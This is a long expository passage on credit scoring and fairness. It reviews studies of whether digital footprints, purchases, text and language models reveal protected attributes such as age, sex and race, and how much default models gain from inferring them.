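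Björkegren and Grissen recommend that lenders use traces that are hard to fake, such as spending and travel. Text is much easier to fake, especially now that a chatbot can write it. *When Words Sweat* relies on loan requests from 2007 and 2008, when borrowers or people they knew had to do the writing themselves. If a chatbot removes the pleas and blessings from a request, the lender loses whatever those words revealed. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age*, a 2026 conference paper, studies what happens when borrowers get help. It uses ChatGPT to rewrite old loan descriptions from Prosper much as borrowers might, then compares a market in which lenders carry on as before with one in which they adapt. Because this is a simulation, it cannot establish how real borrowers will use chatbots.

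### People without credit files

The strongest argument for using behavioural traces is that many people have no other evidence to show a lender. CDEP's *Digital credit scoring* (2023), a summary from a Columbia University development economics centre, cites a World Bank figure of 1.7 billion people without access to formal financial services. In India, about 129 million of the 156 million people in the urban group most likely to take up consumer credit have mostly gone without it because they lack a credit history, according to an industry report cited by Agarwal, Alok and colleagues (2020). Many of them own phones. In Kenya, where lenders began in 2012 to score people by their use of mobile money, 27% of the population had taken out a digital loan by 2018.

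Digital traces seem to predict default among people without credit files. At the furniture retailer, 2.49% of purchases by customers without a bureau score ended in default, and the footprint's AUC for them was 0.722. On data held back from training, the AUC was 0.683, almost the same as the 0.688 for customers with a score. Björkegren and Grissen found similar accuracy among the 1,025 telecom customers who had no bureau record. If the company had accepted only those whose phone use would have placed them in the safer half of customers with records, 6.6% of those accepted would have defaulted, compared with 11% of all customers.

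Accurate prediction does not guarantee wider access to credit. Berg and colleagues compared the six weeks before and after the retailer began using digital footprints on 19 October 2015. Wang's summary of the 2019 version also includes the main figures.

| Orders | Default rate, before and after | Share offered deferred payment, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| €100 to €1,100 | 2.54%, 1.19% | 96.7%, 90.0% |
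| Over €1,100, or customer unknown to a basic credit check | 3.62%, 2.33% | 39.0%, 40.1% |
| Low bureau score (part of the second row) | 6.30%, 3.74% | 31.6%, 27.6% |
| No bureau score (part of the second row) | 11.65%, 6.44% | 10.1%, 9.6% |

For the smaller orders, the retailer began using the bureau score and the footprint on the same day, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the footprint. The second row is more informative because the retailer was already using the bureau score for those orders. Their defaults fell by 36%, while slightly more customers received credit.

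The last row matters most for inclusion, and it shows almost no change in the number of people accepted. The retailer still offered credit to about one in ten customers without a score, but to different ones, who paid more reliably. Berg and colleagues argue that this counts as a gain in access, because the retailer could not have tolerated a default rate above 11% for long and would probably have stopped lending to the whole group. That is plausible, since the retailer could not charge riskier customers higher prices to cover its losses, but it remains a guess because the retailer never stopped lending to the group.

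Before the change, the retailer had judged customers without a bureau score by the average creditworthiness of the area where they lived. Berg and colleagues describe the footprint as less discriminatory because credit no longer depended only on a customer's address. The change would reduce any ethnic disparity only if the footprint tracks ethnicity less closely than address does. They compared access to credit by bureau score but not by ethnicity or sex, so it is unclear whether the groups that discrimination law protects benefited.

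### What the default studies reveal about age, sex and ethnicity

Berg and colleagues examined age more closely than any other protected attribute. They added it to a model that already included the digital footprint and the credit bureau score, much as in Prince and Schwarcz's test for proxies, and the weights on the footprint variables barely changed.

The largest change that the economists single out concerned T-Online, whose customers tend to be older and richer. Its coefficient went from -0.35 to -0.27. In terms of odds, a T-Online address went from indicating about 30% lower odds of default than the most common provider to indicating about 24% lower odds. Even this shift is not due to age alone, because the economists added the month, the region and other controls at the same time. Age therefore explains at most a modest part of what the footprint contributes. (The bureau score may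 already have absorbed some of the influence of age, since German bureaus, unlike American ones, may take age and sex into account.)

The result concerns how the traces are used, and age might still be recoverable from them. Berg and colleagues measured the association between age and each trace on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.16 for email provider and 0.12 for device, both lower than the 0.20 for the bureau score. But they measured each trace separately, and a classifier that combined all ten might estimate age considerably better.

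There is less evidence about sex. It had no significant effect on default when added to the model with the other controls, which suggests that a model would gain little by inferring it. The footprint also predicted default equally well for women and men, with an AUC of 0.700 for each. Equal AUCs do not show whether women and men receive the same average score or whether the footprint reveals a customer's sex. The October 2018 draft states that the footprint has a low correlation with sex, but the table it cites has no figures for that correlation.

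The study by Berg and colleagues has no data on ethnicity. It controls for region using the first two digits of the postcode, which divide Germany into fewer than a hundred areas, each far too large to reflect the make-up of a neighbourhood. Berg and colleagues expected regulators to examine whether digital footprints act as proxies for race or sex. In slides from May 2019, they wrote that this risk was likely to matter more for digital footprints than for other alternative data.

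At the telecom company, age and sex correlated very weakly with repayment (about 0.07 and 0.04), so a model could gain little from either alone. Björkegren and Grissen report broadly similar accuracy for women and men, with wide margins of error. They left out the identities of the people customers called because they were reluctant to let those contacts affect a customer's chance of getting a loan. This may also have removed information about ethnicity or religion, but they did not test whether it did.

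Loan requests can disclose protected attributes. A writer who mentions a spouse reveals marital status, and one who blesses the lender gives some indication of religion. Lenders once recorded such details openly. Wang reproduces a credit evaluation from the 1930s stating that the applicant is unmarried but "has a few dates". A model that learns from the wording of loan requests can give the same applicant a lower score without anyone writing such a remark. It is harder to establish whether the lower score is due to religion or marriage, since people may also mention God and family when they are desperate for money.

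## Studies that predict protected attributes from behaviour

Berg and colleagues trained their models to predict default, so their study of the furniture retailer's records did not show whether ten digital traces together would reveal a customer's age or sex. Other researchers have trained models to predict the protected attribute itself, using data from people whose attribute is recorded. Their results show how well the attribute can be predicted from a given kind of trace, but not whether a default model would encode or use it.

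### Facebook Likes

In the best-known study of this kind, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used a Facebook app to collect the Likes of 58,466 American volunteers, at a time when Likes were public by default. They built a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 pages, and entered 1 where the user had liked the page and 0 elsewhere. They then used singular value decomposition, which replaces many overlapping columns with a few weighted combinations of them, to reduce each row to 100 numbers, or 30 for attributes known for relatively few users. Finally, they fitted a regression to predict each attribute from those numbers and tested it on users held out of training.

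| Distinction | AUC | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| African American or white | 0.95 | Researchers looked at profile pictures |
| Male or female | 0.93 | Facebook profile |
| Gay or straight, among men | 0.88 | "Interested in" field of the profile |
| Democrat or Republican | 0.85 | Political views on the profile |
| Christian or Muslim | 0.82 | Facebook profile |
| Gay or straight, among women | 0.75 | "Interested in" field of the profile |

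Predicted age had a correlation of 0.75 with actual age.

Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on weaker but more common signals, such as liking Britney Spears. These results support Dwork and colleagues' argument that deleting profile fields would not hide a man's sexual orientation.

### What an AUC of 0.88 means for a small group

According to the paper's abstract, the model "correctly discriminates between homosexual and heterosexual men in 88% of cases". This figure is an AUC, so each "case" is a pair of men, one gay and one straight, and the model is correct when it gives the gay man the higher score. A company that wants to label its users has to classify them individually, and the 88% figure does not measure how often those labels would be correct.

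Kosinski and colleagues labelled 4.3% of the men in their sample as gay. In a group of 1,000 men with the same proportions, 43 would be gay and 957 straight. An AUC alone does not determine how many errors a model will make. But if the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.88 and a cut-off halfway between the two averages would classify about 80% of each group correctly. It would flag 34 of the 43 gay men and 194 of the 957 straight men, so only 15% of the men it flagged would be gay.

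A stricter cut-off improves the results, but if the model flagged only the 43 men with the highest scores, just 17 or so of them would be gay. Someone who ignored the Likes and called all 1,000 men straight would classify 957 of them correctly, more than the model does with either cut-off.

The model may be useful to a company even if it labels individuals poorly. A man flagged at the first cut-off is over three times as likely to be gay as a man picked at random, which might be enough for an advertiser. Even a modest shift in P(z|x), the probability of belonging to a group, can also change a default model's score without the model labelling anyone.

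### Which traces reveal which attributes

*What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* (Hinds and Joinson, 2018) reviews 327 studies that predicted at least one of 14 attributes from online or phone data. The table gives the number of studies for six of these attributes and some of the behavioural traces researchers used.

| Attribute | Studies | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 241 | Wording, Likes, search queries, phone apps, call records, music listening |
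| Age | 157 | Wording, Likes, call and text records, phone movement, music listening |
| Ethnicity or race | 20 | Wording, Likes, browsing histories, keystrokes, phone apps, music listening |
| Family and relationships | 19 | Wording, Likes, phone apps, call records |
| Religion | 8 | Wording, Likes, phone apps |
| Sexual orientation | 7 | Likes, check-ins at places, friends' profiles |

Hinds and Joinson found that the accuracy of predictions often reached 80% for sex and 70% for age. An annual competition produced 105 of the 241 studies of sex. There is much less evidence on ethnicity and religion. They also found results hard to compare across laboratories, because researchers reported different measures and often didn't report which features mattered.

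Models can infer a person's protected attributes partly from other people's behaviour. In one reviewed study, a model predicted the sex of Twitter users about as accurately from the accounts connected to theirs (80.0%) as from their own (79.5%). A model may therefore still be able to infer a user's protected attributes from their friends, even if the user posts nothing revealing.

Shopping records are closer to what lenders and advertisers hold. Berke, Pentland and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*, studied 1.8 million purchases by 4,248 American customers who had also completed a survey. The model's only inputs were whether a customer had ever bought from each of 1,619 product categories. The AUC was 0.91 for identifying women, 0.81 for Black customers, 0.79 for white customers and 0.76 for Asian customers. Among age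 groups, it was highest for people aged 55 and over, at 0.87, and lowest for those aged 35 to 54, at 0.71. Part of the result for sex is unsurprising, since Berke and colleagues marked categories as men's or women's where the product title did so. The purchases associated with race were less obvious. For example, customers who bought pickles were more likely to be white and less likely to be Black.

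A company the size of Amazon could probably exceed these figures. The AUCs for race were still rising when Berke and colleagues ran out of categories to add. Many customers also shared an account or a household, which made it harder to link purchases to one person. Among customers who lived alone and did not share their account, the AUC for women rose to 0.97.

Cheng and colleagues gained much less from their extra health features, but they started with names and addresses, which the Amazon models lacked. The two results are compatible if an address would reveal much of what purchases reveal about race.

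*Coming Apart?* (Bertrand and Kamenica, 2023) measured the cultural distance between two groups of Americans by how well an algorithm could predict a person's group from their media, purchases, use of time or social attitudes. According to Chicago Booth, the best single predictor of high income in 2016 was owning an iPhone, which gave the correct answer 69% of the time. The test included only people in the top and bottom quarters of the income distribution, so random guessing would be right half the time. The paper also found that white and non-white Americans had grown further apart in what they buy, while men's and women's use of time had become more similar until 1995, after which the difference stayed the same.

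Income is rarely a protected attribute, but it differs between protected groups and matters to lenders. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) predicted the income of 2,623 Americans with a correlation of 0.27 from Likes, 0.41 from status updates and 0.43 from both. The combined model explained about 18% of the variation in income. Age, sex, ethnicity, education, industry and the average income of the postcode together predicted income about as well, with a correlation of 0.42. Adding Likes to these characteristics did not improve the prediction, but adding status updates raised the correlation to 0.48. The information about income in Likes therefore seems to overlap almost entirely with people's social characteristics.

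### Language models that read ordinary text

The older studies needed labelled examples to train a model for each attribute. A large language model needs only an instruction, because it has already learned associations between wording and groups from its training text. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Beyond Memorization* with 520 Reddit profiles. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. Across eight attributes, GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 97.8% for sex, 78.3% for age and 62.5% for income. After the researchers removed places, ages and similar details with a commercial tool, accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%.

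Staab and colleagues labelled their data in a way that inflates these figures. They chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, read the profiles themselves, and recorded the attributes they could work out. They then tested the models only on labels they were at least "quite certain" of, so the test leaves out people whose comments reveal nothing to a careful reader. It shows that GPT-4 could nearly match human readers at about a hundredth of the cost, but it doesn't measure how much ordinary writing reveals.

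*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) avoided this problem by asking people for their attributes. The researchers obtained complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and removed messages in which users stated facts such as their age or sex. They then used Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to predict each user's attributes from the remaining messages. They scored the predictions by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of each group's members that the model correctly identifies.

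| Attribute | F1, Llama 3.3 | F1, always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Sex | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age, in four brackets | 0.51 | 0.23 |

These averages hide large differences between groups. The model correctly identified the gender of 89% of the men but only half of the women, and the age group of none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. When explaining its guesses, it often treated technical topics as a sign that the user was male, and fluent English as a sign that the user was American, though a model's explanation need not describe what produced its guess. A model can therefore infer an attribute for people who fit a stereotype but not for others in the same group.

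A single conversation reveals much less than a full history. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, asked Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, to infer seven attributes from each of 7,481 real conversations. The model did better than always guessing the largest group only for sex and proficiency in English. For ethnicity it did worse, scoring 68.4 when always guessing the largest group would have scored 73.2. The amount of text probably explains part of the contrast with Zaman and Garimella's results, since Kosinski and colleagues also found that predictions improved as they added Likes.

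A model may also guess when it has no evidence. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 neutral questions, such as how to improve a credit score, and asked them to infer the writer's sex, race, education, social status and location. There are no right answers, so the audit measures how often models guess, not how accurately. Grok-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Most models that guessed tended to guess that the writer was male, white, urban and highly educated. Telling models to abstain when they lacked evidence nearly eliminated guesses about sex and race. But a model that declines to guess may still be able to infer these attributes from text that does contain evidence.

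How much a text appears to reveal also depends on which model is used. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The youngest had written the most formal answer. Claude Fable 5 matched 94% correctly, while Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 did no better than chance, despite average stated confidence of 73% to 88%. When Lee withheld the three possible ages, even Fable 5 estimated the 17-year-old's age to within about three years in only 26% of trials. Three texts are far too few to estimate accuracy in general. *Beyond the Name* (2026), a broader study of résumés with the names removed, reports that open models recovered the applicant's ethnocultural group 76% of the time overall. With only the faintest cues, the rate ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model.

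Simpler tools can find some of the same information. In *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026), basic classifiers trained on numerical representations of Reddit comments predicted sex and age more readily than personality. A company that holds names may not need behavioural traces to estimate ethnicity. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026), Dasanaike used language models to classify American voters by race from their names with up to 84.7% accuracy. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses surname and address and reached 68.2% on the same kind of sample.

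Some companies openly infer a protected attribute. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* explains that ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age and the hours when the user is active. The system may also use the general topics a user discusses, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Users it places under 18 get a version with extra protections, which adults can leave by verifying their age.

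### Volunteers, labels and changing habits

Most of these samples consist of people who agreed to share their data, and such people differ from the customers of a bank or a shop. Kosinski's volunteers averaged 26 years old. Only 11% of the Amazon customers were 55 or over. Matz and colleagues began with 7,180 respondents and excluded almost two thirds of them, some for careless answers and others because they had too few Likes or had written too little. Excluding people with too little activity matters most here, because a company's less active users will be harder to predict.

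People who state an attribute publicly may also be easier to classify than people who don't. In a test of this described by Hinds and Joinson, Cohen and Ruths predicted political orientation on Twitter with 91% accuracy for politicians, 84% for users who declared their views in their profiles, and 68% for users who only talked about politics. The same problem could affect Kosinski and colleagues' result for gay men. They could label only men who had filled in the "Interested in" field, so men who kept their orientation private were either missing or possibly mislabelled. The AUC of 0.88 may not apply to these men, whom an accurate inference could harm most.

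Reducing an attribute to two classes also makes it easier to predict. The AUC of 0.95 for race comes from comparing African American with white users, and excludes the 13% of labelled users who were neither. Another group of researchers asked Twitter users to place themselves on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal. Their model predicted the right point only 22% to 27% of the time, compared with about 14% for random guessing.

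These models also go out of date as habits change. In an earlier version of Bertrand and Kamenica's paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The still-coherent culture that is the United States* (2018), the brand most predictive of high income was Grey Poupon mustard in 1992, Land O'Lakes butter in 2004 and Apple by 2016. Yet rich and poor remained about as easy to tell apart by their purchases throughout, because new products replaced the old ones as signs of income. A regulator's list of forbidden proxies would also go out of date, while a company that retrained its model on current data could still infer the attribute.

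## How much of a default model's accuracy comes from inferring the group

To test whether a default model benefits from inferring a borrower's group, researchers need records of attributes and loans for the same people. Most of the prediction studies had the attributes but not the loans. American lenders are generally not allowed to collect data on race, but the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires mortgage lenders to report it. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020) linked these reports to credit scores and repayment records for 9.4 million US mortgages issued between 2009 and 2013. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within three years.

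The economists compared a logistic regression, or logit, the traditional tool for this task, with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Both models used the borrower's income and credit score, the loan's size relative to the home's value, and details such as the loan's purpose and the state. The forest predicted default better on loans not used in training. They wanted to know whether it did so by inferring race.

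### Flexibility and triangulation

A logit gives each feature its own weight and adds up the results. A forest can fit curves and treat each combination of features separately. Fuster and colleagues distinguish two ways in which this freedom can improve predictions:

- **Flexibility:** The true relationship between the features and default is curved or depends on combinations, in the same way for every group. The forest fits it better.
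- **Triangulation:** Race helps to predict default, and the forest finds patterns in the other features that indicate race.

Suppose blue borrowers default at a rate of 4% and red borrowers at 2%, whatever their income. Blue borrowers make up 60% of people with low incomes, 20% of those with middle incomes and 60% of those with high incomes. The default rate is then 3.2% at both ends of the income scale and 2.4% in the middle. If the low and high bands are equally large, a straight line fitted to income is flat, so its predictions carry no information about group. A model that can fit a curve will predict more defaults at both ends, and a lender using it to set prices will charge blue borrowers more on average. But the same curve would appear if people with very low and very high incomes defaulted more often in both groups. As with the phone types in worlds 1 and 2, only data on group can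 tell the two explanations apart.

### Splitting the gain in accuracy

Fuster and colleagues separated them by adding race and the forest one at a time:

1. They began with a logit that had no access to race. It sorted income, credit score and relative loan size into narrow bands, each with its own weight.
2. They added race, and then interactions between race and the other features, which allow a credit score, for example, to count differently for each group.
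3. They replaced this logit with a forest that also had race as an input. A model that already has race cannot gain by inferring it, so any further improvement comes from flexibility.

They then reversed the order, switching to the forest before adding race. The table gives each step's share of the total improvement. Precision here is the fraction of predicted defaults that are true defaults, and R² is the fraction of the variation in default that the model explains.

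| Measure | Race first | Then forest | Forest first | Then race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 8% | 92% | 90% | 10% |
| Precision | 31% | 69% | 94% | 6% |
| R² | 8% | 92% | 93% | 7% |

Flexibility accounts for most of the gain by every measure and in either order. The precision result is the least certain. Race accounts for 31% of the gain in precision when it is added first, to the logit, and 6% when it is added last, to the forest. That fits a forest that had already inferred race, since adding race should then help it less than it helps the logit. But Fuster and colleagues also give estimates without the interactions, in which race accounts for 8% when added first and 23% when added last. The precision figures are therefore weak evidence either way. By AUC, race helps the forest slightly more than the logit in both sets of estimates, whereas heavy triangulation would produce the opposite.

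These percentages are shares of a small improvement. In the second set of estimates, the AUC rises from 0.857 for the logit without race to 0.864 for the forest with race. The decomposition covers only this increase, so it does not show how much, if any, of the logit's 0.857 comes from features that stand in for race.

Two other results suggest that this part is small too. When Fuster and colleagues used the same features to predict whether a borrower was Black or Hispanic, the logit and the forest each had an AUC of about 0.75. The features therefore left much about race unknown, so adding race to the default logit gave it new information, but its AUC rose by only 0.0004. The increase should have been larger if race strongly predicted default among borrowers with similar features. The scores of a small group could still have changed considerably with little effect on the AUC for all borrowers.

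### Wider price gaps with little triangulation

The random forest affected racial groups unequally even though most of its advantage came from flexibility. Fuster and colleagues used both models' predictions to simulate a market where competing lenders charge each borrower a rate that just covers expected losses and reject anyone for whom no such rate exists.

| | Logit | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants accepted | 77.7% | 79.3% |
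| White non-Hispanic applicants accepted | 90.3% | 91.1% |
| Black borrowers' average rate, relative to the market average | +0.022 points | +0.060 points |
| White non-Hispanic borrowers' average rate, relative to the market average | -0.083 points | -0.090 points |

The gap in acceptance narrowed slightly, while the gap in interest rates grew from 0.105 to 0.150 percentage points. This increase is partly because the forest accepts riskier borrowers, who pay high rates. Among borrowers accepted by both models, the average rate rose by about 0.01 points for Black and Hispanic borrowers and fell by about 0.02 points for white and Asian borrowers. Rates also became more spread out within every group, most among Black borrowers.

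A disparity can therefore widen when a model fits ordinary features more closely. But the decomposition applies only to accuracy, and triangulation could account for a larger share of the gap in rates than of the accuracy.

Machine learning does not always leave minority borrowers worse off. *Credit Scores* (2024) compares a machine learning model with the conventional credit score and finds that accuracy improves most for young, low-income and minority consumers, because the model handles short credit histories and past defaults better. This is compatible with the mortgage results for two reasons. The conventional score penalises short histories heavily, so it is easier to improve on than a logit with the same inputs as the forest. Many members of a group can also receive a worse score even when scores for the group become more accurate overall.

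### Errors that remain when a model lacks the group

Another way to detect incomplete inference is to compare predicted and actual default rates within each group. In world 1, where only the group affects default, a model that isn't given the group underestimates A's risk and overestimates B's. In world 2, its predictions are right on average for both groups.

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, found errors like those in world 1. They studied 79,251 personal loans that an American online lending platform issued in 2019 and had every variable in the platform's underwriting model, including non-traditional ones. The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers trained a model on the same variables, without race or sex. Their model overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Adding race and sex corrected these errors.

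On this platform, race and sex helped to predict default even after the model had used everything else the lender recorded. A model could therefore improve its accuracy by inferring them. The remaining errors show that this model had not inferred them completely, but not how much it had inferred, because a model that inferred nothing about race would also underestimate the risk of a group with more defaults. Coots and colleagues also had to estimate sex from first names and race from surnames and addresses, using BISG, so some of the apparent effect of race could be an effect of neighbourhood.

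### Dropping race and its closest correlates

In *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Spiess (2019) removed race from a default model, and then the features most closely related to it. They started from the Boston mortgage applications that Gillis later used to predict age and marital status. Those records include race but not repayment, so Gillis and Spiess constructed a probability of default for each applicant from data on loan approvals, and scaled the probabilities to match realistic overall default rates. They trained a random forest on 2,000 simulated borrowers with about fifty variables each, and compared its predictions for 2,000 others.

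Gillis and Spiess found that the typical predicted default risk differed between white, Black and Hispanic borrowers when race was an input. Removing race changed these differences little. Also removing the ten variables most strongly correlated with race reduced the differences but did not eliminate them.

This is good evidence that feature exclusion may do little to equalise prices. Gillis and Spiess connect it to how easily a model can reconstruct one variable from many others, but their simulation does not test whether the forest did so. They assumed that race has no direct effect on default, and that groups differ only because their other characteristics do. Under that assumption, as in world 2, a model with all the relevant features does not become more accurate by inferring race, and the gap persists because the features differ between groups. Once the ten correlates are removed, the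 forest may benefit from reconstructing them, since some may affect default, but it is then recovering the missing features rather than race. Gillis and Spiess warn against treating their figures as facts about real borrowers.

Some lenders drop features that correlate with race, and *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference* (2024) applies the same approach on a larger scale. From 1,012 features, it removes 89: race and every feature whose correlation with being Black is above 0.05 or below -0.05. A model with every feature, including race, was more accurate than the reduced model. But because the reduced model leaves out race and its correlates together, the comparison cannot show whether the lost accuracy came from race or from legitimate information in the correlated features. The remaining 923 features could also reveal race in combination, even though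 each correlates with it only weakly.

### Inverse modelling of credit-card records from Taiwan

Inverse modelling means training a second model to predict the protected attribute from a lender's own features. Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari applied it in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) to a public dataset of 30,000 credit-card clients in Taiwan. The records contain each client's sex, age, education, marital status, credit limit, bills and payments, and whether they defaulted. Navya and colleagues trained twelve models to predict default without sex as an input, using two kinds of algorithm, three ways of correcting for the small number of defaulters, and inputs with or without age, education and marital status.

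All twelve models looked fair by the usual measures. Their rates of favourable decisions were nearly the same for both sexes, as were their error rates. But the inverse models predicted sex with an AUC of up to 0.65. Navya and colleagues conclude that "fairness through blindness" fails, and that the default models learn to discriminate through proxies that standard audits miss.

An AUC of 0.65 is not much better than chance. If there were equal numbers of women and men and their scores followed bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off would classify about 61% of clients correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The AUC was lower with financial data alone, and age and marital status were the most helpful inputs.

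Inverse modelling measures only whether sex can be recovered from the inputs. To argue that the default model uses sex, Navya and colleagues used SHAP, which divides each prediction into contributions from individual features. They found that age and marital status contributed differently to the predictions for women and for men, and took this as a sign that the model's logic shifts with the client's sex.

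But a model without sex as an input applies the same rule to everyone, so average contributions will differ whenever women and men have different ages, incomes or credit limits. In world 2, phone type contributes more to group A's scores than to group B's because more members of A own phone 1, even though the model gains nothing from inferring the group. The differences in Taiwan may also be small. The largest test statistic, for age, was -6.976. If the test covered all 30,000 clients, with roughly equal numbers of women and men, that corresponds to a gap of about 0.08 standard deviations, which is detectable mainly because the sample is so large.

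Navya and colleagues also point out that the credit limit and the latest bill help predict both default and sex. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) treats this combination as a warning sign. Its method searches a model for parts that are both associated with a protected attribute and influential on the decision. In its example, a bank deletes gender from its data but keeps a relationship status field whose possible values include "husband" and "wife". That field nearly reveals gender, whereas a credit limit in Taiwan reveals little about it. Association and influence together do not establish why a feature predicts default. A low credit limit could indicate financial trouble equally well for both sexes.

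Because the dataset records sex, Navya and colleagues could have run a more direct test by adding sex to the default model and checking whether accuracy improved and whether the weight on the credit limit changed. They report no such comparison and leave tracing the indirect influence of sex to future work. The fairness measures don't rule out that the model uses sex, since effects that cancel can hide its use. The study establishes that sex is weakly recoverable and that there is almost no disparity, but it does not establish hidden discrimination.

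### The missing data on digital footprints

None of these datasets consists mainly of digital footprints, the traces people leave online. Berg and colleagues had digital footprints, age and sex for the furniture retailer's customers, but did not do a decomposition like the one for mortgages. No published study appears to combine digital footprints, repayment and recorded race or ethnicity for the same borrowers.

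The closest substitute uses supermarket purchases. Lee and Yang (2024), in *Properties of Alternative Data for Fairer Credit Risk Predictions*, obtained records from a conglomerate in Asia and Africa that owns a credit-card company and a supermarket chain. They matched 30,005 cardholders' purchases with their repayments and the gender they gave when joining a membership scheme. A model that used conventional financial data was about 2.3% less accurate for women than for men. Lee and Yang then added purchases from 410 product categories, one category at a time. Depending on the category, the gap in accuracy grew by up to 70% or shrank by up to 142%. Where it shrank by more than 100%, the model became more accurate for women than for men.

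Lee and Yang explain the variation partly by how well each category reveals gender. Suppose only women buy feminine hygiene products, and women who spend more on them default less often. A model that isn't given gender can then learn a pattern that applies only to women and predict their defaults better. Inferring gender thus helps close a gap in accuracy. But Lee and Yang measured accuracy for each gender, not how much a person's score depends on inferred gender. Their sample also contains only people who already had a card, 86% of them men.

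Records from American online lenders include repayment and many non-traditional features, but not race. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) uses about 260,000 such borrowers and assigns each one the most likely race according to BISG. These labels are a poor substitute for recorded race for studying what a model infers, because BISG relies on address. Features that track neighbourhood will seem to reveal race partly because BISG used neighbourhood to assign the labels.

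*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) suggests that a regulator could test a future American footprint model by adding race and measuring how far R² rises. If it rose by five percentage points, race would explain 5% of repayment in that model, and the regulator would prefer whichever competing model had the smallest increase. Used alone, this test could lead the regulator to choose the wrong model. If a footprint identified race perfectly, adding race would change nothing, and the model would appear to have no proxy power even if all its accuracy came from race. The regulator would also need an inverse model to measure how well the footprint already predicts race.

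A proper study would need the individual traces recorded at the time of application, the outcome of each loan, and each borrower's self-reported race or ethnicity. It would also need a very large sample. The furniture retailer's customers with a bureau score defaulted on only about 2,400 purchases. A minority that made 5% of the purchases and defaulted at the average rate would account for about 120 of those defaults, and a test set containing 30% of the data would include only about 36 of them. Ideally, the lender would also have accepted some applicants at random, so that the records include people it would normally refuse.

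With such data, researchers could train one model without the group and another with it, then average the second model's predictions over the groups, using the same group proportions for every customer. In world 1, the averaged prediction is 3% for every customer, while the model without the group predicts 3.6% or 2.4% depending on the customer's phone. The difference of 0.6 points in each direction is the part of the score that comes from inferring the group.

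## What models encode internally, and whether they act on it

Researchers need only a model's inputs and outputs to compare its scores with and without the group. If they also have access to the model's internals, they can look for the attribute there and alter what they find to see whether the output changes.

### Probes and floors

A neural network turns its input into successive sets of intermediate numbers, called activations, and computes its output from the last set. Suppose the online shop scores customers with such a network, and a researcher wants to know whether it encodes age. The researcher runs data from 10,000 customers of known age through the network and saves the activations. Without changing the network, the researcher then uses 8,000 of these customers to train a probe to predict age from the activations alone. If the probe predicts the ages of the other 2,000 customers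 well, the activations carry information about age.

Researchers usually use a simple probe, often a weighted sum, because a more flexible one could compute a customer's age from raw data that the network merely passed along. Even a simple probe can mislead researchers. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, cites earlier findings that probes can be accurate on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

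Garg's remedy is to compare each probe with a floor, which is the score of a classifier trained on a simple description of the input, without the model. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could get from the full input, and the gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom. The probe's result then becomes

share of headroom recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Earlier researchers had concluded that Llama-2, a language model from Meta, represents where places are, because a probe on its activations predicted the coordinates of places around the world with an R² of 0.91. Garg reached 0.61 using only the spelling of the names. The probe therefore closed 0.30 of the 0.39 gap between spelling alone and a perfect score of 1, or 77%, so the activations contain a good deal of information that spelling does not. For places within New York City, spelling alone reached 0.33 and the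 best probe reached 0.36. Many of those names include a borough or a number, and a probe that detects little more than these is not evidence that the model has an internal map of the city.

If a probe predicts a protected attribute no better from a model's activations than from its raw inputs, the result can still show that the activations contain information about the attribute, but not that the model inferred it. This distinction matters little to a customer worried about a credit score, because later layers can use information copied from the input as easily as information computed by earlier layers.

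### Age and sex in bank transactions

Some banks compress each customer's transaction history into an embedding, a list of numbers that other models can use to predict fraud, lost customers or credit risk. One method, CoLES, does this without labels. It trains a network to give similar embeddings to overlapping stretches of one customer's history, and different embeddings to stretches from different customers. This rewards the network for encoding any habit that distinguishes customers, which may include habits linked to age or sex.

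*Temporal Contrastive Transformer for Financial Crime Detection* (Butvinik, Marcus and colleagues, May 2026), a paper from the fraud-detection software company NICE Actimize, describes a model trained to pick out the stretch of payments that came next in a customer's history from a batch of alternatives. When the researchers plotted the model's embeddings in two dimensions, customers of similar age lay close together, with gradual transitions between age groups, although age was never a training signal.

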